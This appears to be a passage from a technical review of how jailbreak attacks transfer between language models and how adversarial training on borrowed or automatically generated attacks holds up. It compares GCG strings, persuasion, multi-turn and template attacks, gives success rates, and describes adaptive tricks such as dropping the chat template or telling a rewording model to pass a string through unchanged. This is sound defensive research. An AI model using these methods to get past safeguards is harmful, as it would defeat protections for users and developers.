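An attack on the input replaces $x$ with another input. It has the same effect on both networks because they give the same output for every input. An attack on the internal state adds a vector $\delta$ to that state. This changes the first network's output by $w\cdot\delta$ but the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$, which can be very different.

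Suppose two networks each have an internal state of two numbers, and the first network uses only its first number. The second network stores the same numbers in the opposite order and uses only its second. Adding 5 to the first number in each network changes the first network's output by 5 but not the second's.

If $Q$ is a random rotation, the attack is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. The typical size of its effect is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times that on the first network, where $H$ is the number of internal numbers. For $H = 4{,}096$, this is 1.2%.

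Gupta and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks transfer between eight language models by optimising 80 artificial embeddings placed in front of a request. The embeddings often broke the model they were made for but rarely affected the others. Attacks did transfer well among 13 versions of one Llama 3 model, taken from different points in three fine-tuning runs. The internal states of these versions were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with below 0.05 between independently developed models.

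A developer can therefore reuse jailbreak prompts from other companies' models, but must compute attacks on internal states with the target model or a closely related one. Closely related models also share weaknesses to text attacks. *One Leak Away* (2025) examines models fine-tuned from the same version of Llama 2 and reports that a predictor using only the original model's internal states was about 75% accurate at telling whether a jailbreak would transfer to a fine-tuned version not used to build the predictor.

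The proof covers only networks that behave identically, and real models do not. It shows that text attacks can transfer, but not how often they will. When Gupta and colleagues optimised GCG strings on pairs of models that accept both text and images, a single string could succeed anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time on the other 14 models. GCG chooses its text using the gradients of its source models, so the text may depend on details that other models lack.

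### Strategies and conversations

Attacks in ordinary language depend less on such details. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks directly on ten models, the newest from 2025. They also crafted prompts on four source models and tried them on three others. The table shows success rates in percent for seven of the attacks. The last column gives the number of tokens needed to create one attack on Llama 3 8B.

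| Attack | Method | Lowest and highest direct success | Success after transfer | Tokens |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LLM-Adaptive | Template plus an optimised string | 0–99 | 43.4 | 444,000 |
| PAP | Persuasive rewording | 10–75 | 35.8 | 13,800 |
| ReNeLLM | Request hidden in another task | 0–91 | 32.3 | 5,700 |
| ActorBreaker | Conversation over several turns | 25–80 | 30.6 | 81,800 |
| CodeAttacker | Fixed template based on code | 28–80 | 18.0 | 900 |
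| GPTFuzzer | Automatic variants of known templates | 1–93 | 7.8 | 16,000 |
| CipherChat | Encoded request | 1–68 | 3.7 | 3,900 |

The attack with an optimised string had the highest success rate after transfer, which seems to contradict Meade and colleagues. But this attack also uses a template, and Xu and colleagues attribute its transfer to many models' tendency to continue an answer that has begun with an agreeable word. Its direct success rate was over 90% on six models and at most 5% on the other four.

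The multi-turn attack succeeded at least 25% of the time on each of the ten models. Xu and colleagues suggest that many models are vulnerable to long conversations because safety training consists mostly of short, single exchanges.

The reported transfer ratio, which is the success rate on the target model divided by the rate on the source model, is easy to misread. The attacks CodeAttacker and Flip apply a fixed rewriting rule and do not adapt to the source, yet their ratios are 0.42 and 1.32. The differences must come from how easily each model breaks, not from how closely the prompts fit the source. The ratio can also be large because the source rate is very low. DrAttack has the highest ratio, 2.62, but succeeded only 11.4% of the time after transfer.

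Natural-language attacks also take fewer tokens to collect. PAP used 3% as many tokens as LLM-Adaptive, and its success rate after transfer was 83% of LLM-Adaptive's.

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured attacks by the arithmetic operations they needed, which allows a fairer comparison between GCG, a gradient search, and hand-written templates. Jailbreaking Qwen 2.5 7B on half of the requests took about 400 trillion operations with GCG and 23 trillion with templates. Between the versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73% for GCG, but only from 99% to 94% for templates.

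They also tried GCG strings from a small source model on Qwen3-8B, and 15% of the requests succeeded. The rate rose quickly and then levelled off, which they take as a sign that more computation would not help. But the search ran for only ten steps, compared with an average of about 1,730 in Meade and colleagues' experiments, so this evidence is weak. The paper is also inconsistent about the source model, naming Qwen2.5-0.5B in the results and a version of Tülu 3 in the description of the experiment.

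There is less evidence on commercial models. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) describes a method that learns which jailbreaks from a large collection work best. In preliminary tests, jailbreaks selected on open models succeeded 21% of the time on commercial ones. The commercial services filter their inputs, so the success rate may be higher against the models alone.

### Shared and peculiar weaknesses

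Chang and colleagues provide the best estimate of how much of a model's vulnerability testing another model would reveal, using their models with identical safety training. For 3,212 jailbreak prompts, they measured how often each model failed to refuse, then correlated these rates between models, correcting for the noise from sampling only 20 answers per prompt.

The correlation was 0.98 for two models from the same pretraining run, 0.81 for separate runs on the same data and 0.78 for runs on different data. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation between prompts in one model's rates that another model's rates can predict, which is about 96% for models from the same run and 61% for models with different pretraining data.

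The other 39% is systematic. A model's failure rates on 50 randomly chosen prompts identified its pretraining run among all 75 runs with 98% accuracy. A developer also cannot reproduce these weaknesses by repeating the training. When the researchers pretrained one model again with the same random seed on different hardware, the result resembled the original only slightly more than a fresh run did.

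Models are alike mostly in general ways, such as refusing the bluntest requests and failing under the strongest templates. They differ more in which template works with which request. After the researchers removed the average effect of each template and each request, the gap between same-run and separate-run correlations grew from 0.21 to 0.53.

This supports only part of Angell and colleagues' conclusion. Many weaknesses are common to different models, but a substantial share are specific to one pretraining run. The 61% estimate may also be too high for models from different companies, because Chang and colleagues' models all had the same design and safety training.

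### What borrowed attacks can teach

A prompt that the target already refuses has almost no effect in training. Suppose for simplicity that the refusal is a single token. If the target assigns it a probability of 99%, the loss is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01. At a probability of 5%, the loss is about 3.0. If a developer collects 10,000 attack prompts from other models and only 15% of them work on the target, most of the useful training comes from those 1,500. Testing the prompts on the target first takes little compute and shows which ones work.

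The best prompts to borrow for training are those that work on many models, because an attacker could discover the weaknesses they expose on almost any source model. The results above suggest looking for these prompts among natural-language strategies and long conversations. But fixing those weaknesses may not help against optimised strings. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training on natural-language attacks. The success rate of an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request fell from 98% to 75%, while GCG's rose from 36% to 67%.

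Attacks collected from other models will exploit weaknesses unique to the target only by luck. An attacker who relies on the same public models will have the same difficulty finding these weaknesses, so missing them in training matters most when the attacker can query the target or use its weights.

The developer can use a source model that outsiders usually lack, one from the same pretraining run as the target but with separate safety training. The correlation of 0.98 suggests that such a model would share nearly all of the target's weaknesses to known jailbreaks, and Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that even attacks on internal states might transfer. But if the source model stays fixed, it keeps the weaknesses the target had before adversarial training, so its weaknesses match the target's less well as training changes the target.

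## How much the variety of training attacks matters

Attacks that transfer well are still poor training data if they all exploit the same weakness. The experiments closest to ensemble adversarial training for language models therefore focus on variety. They come from automated red-teaming, in which an attacker model learns to write prompts that make a source model give harmful answers. Researchers then train a target model, which may be the source model itself, to refuse these prompts.

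### How an attacker model learns

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, trained attacker models by reinforcement learning. The attacker writes a prompt $x$, the source model answers it several times, and a classifier estimates how likely each answer is to be harmful. The reward is

$$R(x) = \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\log p(\text{harmful}\mid x,y)\big]\Big)\cdot p_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

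- $y$ is an answer from the source model, and $\mathbb{E}_y$ is an average over its answers.
- $p(\text{harmful}\mid x,y)$ is the classifier's estimate.
- $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the probability that an ordinary language model would write the prompt. It is tiny for gibberish, so the attacker earns little by writing it.
- $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much the two parts count. A smaller value gives its part more influence.

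Most reinforcement learning maximises average reward, which favours an attacker that repeats its best prompt. Suppose only three prompts work, with rewards of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. An attacker that writes them equally often averages 0.90, but one that always writes the first averages 0.95. This kind of repetition is called mode collapse. A target trained on a collapsed attacker's prompts may learn little more than to refuse one prompt.

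Lee and colleagues instead trained the attacker as a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which should write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. For each prompt, training reduces

$$\big(\log Z + \log q(x) - \log R(x)\big)^2,$$

where $q(x)$ is the probability that the attacker writes $x$, and $Z$ is a learned number that should approach the total reward of all possible prompts. The loss is zero for every prompt only if $q(x) = R(x)/Z$. In the example $Z$ is 2.70, so the attacker would write each of the three prompts about a third of the time.

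Balancing $\beta$ and $\gamma$ is hard in practice, so Lee and colleagues added a second stage. They kept every first-stage prompt that scored well enough and trained a fresh copy of the attacker to imitate them, giving each prompt equal weight. Against a small Gemma model, this raised the attack success rate from 11.6% to 85.2%.

Variety also helped the prompts transfer. An attacker trained by ordinary reinforcement learning wrote almost the same prompt every time. Its prompts succeeded in 98.5% of attempts against the Gemma source model and 90.8% against a Mistral model, but never against nine other models. Prompts from the two-stage GFlowNet worked on the Mistral model and all nine others, with success rates between 23% and 77%.

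### From prompts to refusals

To make training data, Lee and colleagues collected 1,024 prompts from each of six attackers. They gave each prompt to the Gemma model with an added instruction to refuse it, and saved the answer. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each attacker's prompts and the saved answers, leaving out the instruction so that the model would learn to refuse without it.

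Finally, they attacked every trained copy with prompts from every attacker. The copy trained on two-stage GFlowNet prompts best resisted the other reinforcement learning attackers, and no other copy withstood the two-stage GFlowNet prompts.

### Making the attacker move on

GFlowNet attackers still tend to repeat themselves. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of prompts that a GFlowNet wrote against a small Qwen model. The wording varies, but all of them ask how to find out where somebody lives. Once the attacker has found a kind of prompt that earns a high reward, its training does little to push it toward harder ones.

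Their solution is to train the source model to refuse whatever the attacker has already found:

1. Train the attacker for 1,000 steps against the source model.
2. Train the source model to refuse all the successful prompts found so far.
3. Replace the attacker with a fresh copy and empty its store of past prompts.
4. Repeat the process, for five rounds of attacks in all.
5. Train a final attacker to imitate the successful prompts from every round, and use it to write the training set.

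Prompts that worked in one round get little reward in the next, so each new attacker has to find different ones. Retraining the source added only 78 minutes to about 22.5 hours of attacker training.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) provides further evidence that a changing opponent prevents collapse. Researchers sorted the generated prompts into 35 known jailbreak tactics and found that an attacker trained alone mostly used one tactic, while an attacker trained together with its target used a balanced range.

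Yun and colleagues trained one copy of the small Qwen model on GFlowNet prompts and another on Active Attacks prompts. Active Attacks prompts succeeded 31.3% of the time against the GFlowNet-trained copy, but GFlowNet prompts succeeded only 0.07% of the time against the copy trained on Active Attacks. The 31.3% is the average of three runs that differed widely (standard deviation 26 percentage points).

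### One small source, nine other targets

The same study contains the closest test of training on another model's attacks. Yun and colleagues collected 1,024 prompts from each attacker, with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the only source, and used them to train nine other models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the defence rate, the percentage of test prompts that did not get a harmful answer. The "few-shot" attacker is a model that is given five harmful prompts and writes more like them, with no training.

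| Target | Trained on few-shot prompts | Trained on GFlowNet prompts | Trained on Active Attacks prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.0 | 64.7 | 97.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4 | 61.9 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.1 | 71.0 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.3 | 56.2 | 98.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.5 | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.8 | 70.5 | 99.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.6 | 85.8 | 98.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88.4 | 91.0 | 99.2 |
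| Gemma 3 27B | 88.9 | 88.7 | 99.4 |
| Average | 75.3 | 76.6 | 98.6 |

Training on Active Attacks prompts gave a defence rate of at least 97% on every target. GFlowNet prompts were much less reliable. On the small Qwen model that the attacks came from, they raised the defence rate to 89.3%, compared with 49.2% for few-shot prompts. On the nine other models, GFlowNet and few-shot prompts were about equally good on average. The advantage of training on this narrow set of attacks thus did not carry over to other models.

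However, the test is easier than it looks. Its prompts came from six attackers, including Active Attacks, all built against the same small Qwen model. The test therefore reused the source model and attack methods from training, and only the targets were new. An outside attacker could build prompts against a different model, or directly against one of the nine targets. Yun and colleagues also do not report how the nine models did before this training, so the table compares training sets but does not show how much each model improved.

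Even before training, the small Qwen model withstood about 99% of the prompts from two of the six attackers, the few-shot attacker and one that had learned to imitate a public collection of harmful prompts. Including such prompts in the test raises every defence rate.

The gain may come from stronger prompts as well as variety, because from the second round on, Active Attacks takes its prompts from a source model that has already learned to refuse earlier ones. Na and colleagues' cascade training applied the same idea to images by taking attacks from a defended classifier.

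### The cross-attack matrix

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, come closer to isolating variety by comparing two attackers that succeeded about equally often against the same small Qwen model but differed greatly in the variety of their prompts. They measured variety by grouping successful prompts with similar meanings and counting the groups. Their GFlowNet baseline succeeded with 94% of its 1,024 prompts, but these formed only 18 groups and used a vocabulary of about 78 words. The Stable-GFlowNet attacker succeeded with 93% and produced 134 groups.

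Kwon and colleagues blame part of the collapse on $Z$, which is hard to estimate when there are so many possible prompts. Their loss avoids it by comparing two prompts at a time:

$$\Big(\log\frac{q(x_1)}{q(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\Big)^2$$

If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the attacker should write it twice as often, whatever the total reward is. Training ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, because the difference may be noise. It also gives no reward to a prompt whose seven least likely tokens are too improbable. This fluency rule replaces the $p_{\text{ref}}$ term and still allows unusual words. With the old loss, the rule increased the number of groups from 14 to 67. The new loss raised the number to 108, and ignoring close pairs raised it to 121.

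The researchers then made a training set from each of four methods, trained a copy of the Qwen model on each set, and attacked every copy with nine methods. Besides the two GFlowNets, the training sets came from:

- **Jailbreak-R1.** Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, first rewarded their attacker for staying on topic and for writing prompts unlike the others in the same batch. They then trained it against three weakened versions of a target, starting with the weakest. Kwon and colleagues used the released attacker without retraining it on their Qwen model.
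- **Rainbow Teaming.** Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, fill a grid with one prompt for each combination of a topic and an attack style. A language model rewrites existing prompts to fit other cells, and a judge keeps whichever prompt draws the more harmful answer.

The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three runs. Each column is a copy of the Qwen model. Each row is an attack, except the first, which averages five simpler attackers, and the last two, which are calculated from all nine attacks.

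| Attack | No added training | Trained on GFlowNet | Trained on Jailbreak-R1 | Trained on Rainbow Teaming | Trained on Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five simpler attackers | 26.35 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| GFlowNet | 93.75 | 4.69 | 19.86 | 64.13 | 0.03 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.36 | 2.96 | 0.26 | 4.82 | 0.55 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.11 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 1.76 | 0.23 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.55 | 22.53 | 56.25 | 83.24 | 0.75 |
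| **Mean of nine attacks** | 43.50 | 3.49 | 8.62 | 17.22 | 0.18 |
| **Maximum** | 93.75 | 22.53 | 56.25 | 83.24 | 0.75 |

Attacks on the model trained on GFlowNet prompts succeed 3.49% of the time on average across the nine attackers. The average is 0.18% for the five simpler attackers and 7.63% for the other four. Stable-GFlowNet has the highest success rate, 22.53%, which is more than six times the overall mean. A developer who looked only at that mean would underestimate the risk from an attacker who chose Stable-GFlowNet.

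The gap between the mean and the maximum is even wider in percentage points for the other two earlier methods. Training on Rainbow Teaming prompts, for example, leaves a mean of 17% and a maximum of 83%. The mean also depends on which attackers the tester includes. Without the five simpler ones, the mean for the model trained on GFlowNet prompts would more than double, to 7.6%.

One figure in the table is probably wrong. Kwon and colleagues give Rainbow Teaming a success rate of 66.11% against the model with no added training, but elsewhere they count 38 successes in 1,024 prompts, or 3.7%. The lower figure fits their description of the method's success rate as low. Using it would reduce the first column's mean to about 37% without affecting the columns for trained models.

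### Was it the variety?

The comparison between the two GFlowNets is the most informative part of the matrix. Both training sets contained well over 900 successful prompts from the same source model, but Stable-GFlowNet prompts got through the defence trained on GFlowNet prompts 22.5% of the time, while GFlowNet prompts got through the defence trained on Stable-GFlowNet prompts 0.03% of the time. Variety is the most obvious difference between the two sets. However, Kwon and colleagues describe their GFlowNet baseline without the second stage that helped a lot in Lee and colleagues' experiments, so the comparison may overstate the new method's advantage.

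The columns for Jailbreak-R1 and Rainbow Teaming are much weaker evidence about variety. These methods produced few successful prompts (about 79 for Jailbreak-R1, and 38 for Rainbow Teaming if the lower count is right), so Kwon and colleagues copied them until each training set had about 900 examples. In the run where the researchers list all three counts, the Jailbreak-R1 set had 78 distinct groups, the Rainbow Teaming set had 33 and the GFlowNet set had 15. The first two sets were more varied by this measure, but they gave weaker protection against Stable-GFlowNet. So having more groups does not guarantee a better defence. The set also needs enough successful examples, and the groups need to resemble the attacks that come later.

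Samvelyan and colleagues got much better results from Rainbow Teaming when they trained on more of its prompts. They ran the method 15 times against a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to produce 1,500 prompts. Training the model on 1,200 of these reduced the success rate of the other 300 from 92% to 0.3%. The training also stopped PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt, although PAIR had succeeded on only 14% of behaviours before training.

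But the 300 held-out test prompts came from the same grid of topics and styles as the training prompts, so they showed only that the model could recognise more examples of the same kind. When the researchers ran Rainbow Teaming again on the trained model, it found new prompts with a success rate of 39%, which could hardly have been predicted from the test results.

Variety can also help when the training attacks target a model's internal states. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* that training on such attacks improved robustness to jailbreaks when the attacks produced a wider range of harmful behaviour instead of pushing the model towards fixed answers.

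### A defence looks best before the next attack

In 2024, GFlowNet prompts gave the best protection of the methods that Lee and colleagues tried. Active Attacks got through a defence trained on these prompts 31% of the time in 2025, and Stable-GFlowNet did so 23% of the time in 2026. With Stable-GFlowNet removed from the rows of the matrix, the highest success rate against the model trained on GFlowNet prompts is 4.7%, which is roughly what a test would have found before anyone invented that attack.

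The maximum of 0.75% for Stable-GFlowNet's own defence has the same weakness, because the defence had trained on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts and no other attack in the matrix is both as varied and as successful. Kwon and colleagues did not include Active Attacks, which would have been a stronger outside test. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes the same pattern in general-purpose models, where attackers routinely devise new attacks that work despite adversarial training.

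### Easy prompts and automatic judges

The two recent studies mostly concern plain harmful requests rather than elaborate jailbreaks. The prompts in Active Attacks were 5 to 20 tokens long, and the models' answers were at most 30 tokens long. Answers of that length are enough to tell whether a model has begun to comply, but often too short to tell whether it would have provided anything dangerous. The matrix also covers only one target model, with 1.5 billion parameters.

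In Active Attacks, the classifier that rewarded the attacker also scored the final test, so the attacker could learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Some of the attacks the classifier accepted are close to harmless, such as a question about the standard treatment for tetanus. Kwon and colleagues checked their attacks with a second classifier, and Stable-GFlowNet's success rate barely changed (93.6%). Rainbow Teaming's fell to 2.3%, close to the lower of its two success rates with the original classifier.

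A model that refused everything would score perfectly on all of these tests. Refusing harmless questions is a real risk when the training data pairs a medical question with a refusal, or when many different prompts get the same stock refusal, as Kwon and colleagues describe. Both groups found that scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, but these benchmarks contain few harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

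### Training on jailbreak techniques

An alternative is to collect the tactics people use in real jailbreak attempts and apply them to many requests. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) did this for WildJailbreak, a public training set of 262,000 prompts with answers. Two language models, Mixtral and GPT-4, rewrote plain harmful requests using two to seven random tactics each. The researchers then discarded prompts that had drifted off topic or lost their harmful intent. They did not optimise the prompts against a source model.

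The set has four parts: plain harmful requests, plain harmless requests, jailbreaks, and harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. The researchers added different parts of the set to the general training data of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Without the harmless parts, the trained model refused about 54% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

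| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks built the same way | Jailbreak templates written by people |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 |
| Plain prompts only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 |
| Jailbreaks and lookalikes only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 |
| All four parts | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 |

Training the model to refuse plain harmful requests gave little protection against jailbreaks. More surprisingly, a model trained on jailbreaks still answered a fifth of plain harmful requests, even though each jailbreak is a plain request in disguise. A developer who adds jailbreaks from other models therefore also needs to keep refusals of plain requests in the training data.

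The last column is the best evidence here on how well training protects against elaborate jailbreaks. Training on all four parts cut the success rate of human-written templates from 66% to 14%, which means much of the protection carried over to them. But these templates still worked eight times as often as jailbreaks built the same way as the training data.

WildJailbreak covers only a tiny share of the possible combinations of harmful requests and attack tactics. Its roughly 50,500 requests and 13,311 tactics allow more than 8 trillion attack instructions with just two tactics each, according to Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer*. Newer work uses the results of earlier attempts to choose which combinations to try next, but a defender still cannot train on them all. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills*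 finds that attackers who combine skills to hide their intent have an inherent advantage.

Training does not have to cover every combination of strategies if the model learns what they have in common. *ARMOR* (2025) tested this with a model trained to look for the hidden intent in a prompt. The researchers removed three strategies from its training data: coded language, role play and unusual output formats. These had made up 20.7% of the strategy-based examples. The model was still safer than two other defended models, STAR and STAIR, on jailbreaks that used the missing strategies. The researchers conclude that it had learned to detect disguised intent in general. However, jailbreak strategies overlap, so the remaining training data may still have contained similar examples.

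Attackers may not need to trick a model to get harmful answers. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024) describes a method in which an unaligned model answers a harmful question and another model turns the answer back into new questions. The new questions are ordinary and contain nothing meant to trick the target, but they still got harmful answers from safety-trained models. A training set made up of jailbreak techniques would not cover this kind of failure.

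### How many source models?

The image experiments suggest that a few well-chosen source models can be better than many similar ones. The language model experiments do not show whether this holds for refusals, because none of them varies the number of source models while keeping everything else the same. Lee et al., Yun et al. and Kwon et al. each took a training set from a single source model. WildJailbreak used two models to write its prompts but did not compare this with using one.

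The choice of source model affects which attacks are available. Samvelyan and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming separately on four open models and tried the resulting prompts on others. Prompts found on Llama 2, which was hard to attack, worked 57% of the time on Llama 3 and 64% on Mistral. Prompts found on Mistral worked only 1% of the time on Llama 2 and 10% on Llama 3. Ball and colleagues found the same asymmetry with optimised strings.

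A small model can still be a useful source. Stable-GFlowNet's prompts, found on the small Qwen model, succeeded about 15% of the time on a Gemma 3 and a Llama 3.2 model, 18% on Qwen3-4B and 51% on gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. (Kwon and colleagues print the last two as 0.18 and 0.51 under a heading for percentages, but they must be fractions, because the number of distinct successful attacks is too high otherwise.)

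*Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) builds a safety benchmark by selecting jailbreaks made on several development models, and reports that combining models and attack methods helped. This may not hold for training data, which has to remove weaknesses rather than just expose them. *ReSI* (2026) varies the attack method rather than the source model, running three attack generators on the same harmful requests and keeping only the prompts that work on the current target.

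Researchers could test the effect of variety directly by training one copy of a target model on 1,000 successful prompts from a single source model and another copy on 1,000 split among several source models. The two sets would need to be equally successful against the target before training. The researchers would then attack both copies with prompts from a new source model, using a method that was not used to produce any of the training prompts.

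## Fixed training attacks against an attacker who adapts

A model can refuse every attack its developer has collected and still fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and optimises new attacks against the defended model itself. Let $D(\theta)$ stand for the prompts that an attack algorithm finds when it runs against a model with weights $\theta$. Suppose a developer runs the algorithm against weights $\theta_0$ and trains on some of the resulting prompts, which changes the weights to $\theta_1$. There are then two ways to measure how often the trained model complies:

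$$\text{old attacks: } \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim D(\theta_0)}\big[c_{\theta_1}(x,\tilde{x})\big] \qquad\quad \text{new attacks: } \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}\sim D(\theta_1)}\big[c_{\theta_1}(x,\tilde{x})\big]$$

As before, $c_{\theta_1}(x,\tilde{x})$ is the chance that the model complies with the attacked prompt $\tilde{x}$. A developer who holds back some of the collected prompts for testing measures the first quantity, but an adaptive attacker achieves the second. Training directly lowers the first, because the test prompts come from the same search as the training prompts. It lowers the second only if the model also refuses prompts that the earlier search did not find. The two quantities can differ in the same way when the training attacks come from another model, whose weights then replace $\theta_0$.

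### One forbidden word

Kim and colleagues measured both quantities in an experiment that trained three small models never to say "purple". Strings found by GCG made all three say it. The rule is exact, so a vague definition of harm can't explain the failures.

The researchers next tried adversarial training. They optimised a set of strings against each model, held ten back for testing, and attached the others at random to half of the training questions, leaving the rest plain. After further preference training on this mixture, they tested the models on the held-out strings and then ran GCG again on the new weights. They also tried the questions in French, where the forbidden word was "violet". The table shows the percentage of the time each model avoided the forbidden word.

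| Test | Llama-IT | Vicuna | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old strings, before adversarial training | 1.1 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Old strings, after adversarial training | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| New strings, after adversarial training | 8.7 | 0.0 | 7.7 |
| French questions, before adversarial training | 98.2 | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| French questions, after adversarial training | 68.1 | 24.6 | 73.3 |

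A developer who stopped at the second row would have reported a perfect defence.

Adversarial training made GCG's search harder against Llama-IT but not against Vicuna. For Llama-IT, GCG needed strings of 100 tokens and about 500 steps before the training, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after it. For Vicuna, the length stayed at 100 tokens and the step count fell from about 1,000 to 500. These comparisons are rough because the earlier step counts are averages over 30 strings, while the later ones are for the single best string.

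Llama-2-chat was the hardest to break. A chat model normally receives text inside a template, a set of markers that show where each turn of the conversation begins and ends. With the template in place, GCG, hand-written prompts and a combination of the two all failed, producing only odd capitalisations of "purple", which the rule allows. The researchers then left the template out during the search and within 1,000 steps found a string that broke the model. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the template out, but a user of a chat service cannot, so the 7.7% applies to an attacker with unusually free access.

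More training data does not seem to stop an attacker who adapts. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of ordinary training questions for Llama-IT, larger sets slowed the attacker's search, but the attack still broke the model when given more steps.

Defences without further training failed in a similar way. The researchers had another language model reword each question before it reached the target. This blocked nearly all the old strings. They then wrote an attack that instructed the rewording model to copy the string unchanged. Against this attack, the three systems avoided the word only 10% to 38% of the time.

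### Recognising the attack instead of the request

The French results suggest that training on one kind of attack went wrong by removing protection that the model already had elsewhere. French questions contain no attack string, and the models had handled them almost perfectly before adversarial training. Afterwards, Vicuna avoided the forbidden word on 24.6% of them, about as often as it had with no safety training at all (23.9%). Part of the drop may come from model selection, since Kim and colleagues chose the earlier versions partly for good results in French and the later ones for other qualities.

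A model can learn to refuse either because of what a prompt asks for or because the prompt looks like a known attack. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, describe when training favours the second rule. Let $z$ be the label of a training prompt, "attack" or "harmless", and let $\phi(x)$ be a surface feature such as a certain word or position. The risk arises when

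$$I(\phi(x);z) \gg I(\text{intent}(x);z),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose every attack in the training data ends in gibberish and no harmless prompt does. A model that rejects all gibberish then makes no mistakes in training, without ever considering what anybody wanted. An adaptive attacker only has to find a prompt without the telltale feature.

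Li and colleagues looked for such rules in models defended with StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to ignore instructions that an attacker has hidden in its data. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. An undefended Llama 3 rejected the second question 4% of the time, while one trained with StruQ rejected it 90% of the time and the first question only 6%. Inserting a word that is common in attacks into a harmless prompt also raised refusals by up to 50%, while a neutral technical word did not. The first result is partly by design, because both defences teach the model to ignore a second instruction when it comes from untrusted data, but the models had learned to decide what to ignore by its position.

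Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, traced one of these rules to SecAlign's training data, which always placed the attacker's instruction at the end. A Llama 3.3 model trained on that data ignored whatever instruction came last, even when it was the user's own request. Moving about half of the injected instructions to the beginning raised the share of harmless tasks the model completed from 15.5% to 84.5% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks for assistants that use tools. The success rate of the benchmark's fixed attacks rose only from 0% to 1.9%, so those attacks alone would barely have distinguished the two models, although the first failed most harmless tasks because of the rule it had learned.

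Similar evidence exists for refusals. One model in *WildTeaming at Scale* learned to refuse jailbreaks but still answered some plain harmful requests. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a Llama 3 model to refuse prompts that use certain phrases to lead it into harmful text. The attack success rate fell substantially for a distinctive phrase but stayed near its old level for phrases common in ordinary writing, even when the training data included those phrases.

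Developers can try to train such shortcuts away. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) reports a method that raised the share of jailbreaks blocked from 82.7% to 91.7% after supervised fine-tuning, and from 92.7% to 97.7% after reinforcement learning, averaged over three attacks absent from the training data. The paper concludes that the resulting model's refusals depend on harmful intent rather than surface features. Three standard attack algorithms are too few to establish that, but the improvement suggests that shortcuts had let some jailbreaks succeed.

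### One forbidden topic

In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied one narrow harm, helping someone make a bomb. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave usable instructions that went well beyond an encyclopedia article, and they had people judge the answers.

The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 3,725 known jailbreaks covering many kinds of harm, mixed with harmless data. They trained three versions with different shares of attack data, because a larger share made the model more resistant to attacks but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

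| Attack | Original model | 11% attack data | 15% attack data | 16% attack data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 321 known jailbreaks | 4.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR, automatic rewording | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand-written prompt | 100 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Optimised string | 100 | 97 | 51 | 0 |

PAIR adapts to its target by revising its prompts in response to the target's answers. Against the original model, it produced 338 answers that the researchers' classifier flagged as harmful. Against the three trained models combined, it produced one, which was a false alarm. Wang, Hughes and colleagues were not surprised, because PAIR's prompts closely resemble the jailbreaks in the training set. Training on a fixed set of attacks can therefore stop an adaptive attack if the attack keeps using prompts similar to those in the set.

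The other two attacks did not. The optimised strings came from a random search guided by the model's output scores, and they failed only against the version trained on the most attack data. Even that version gave one borderline answer, and the researchers thought a better-tuned search might succeed.

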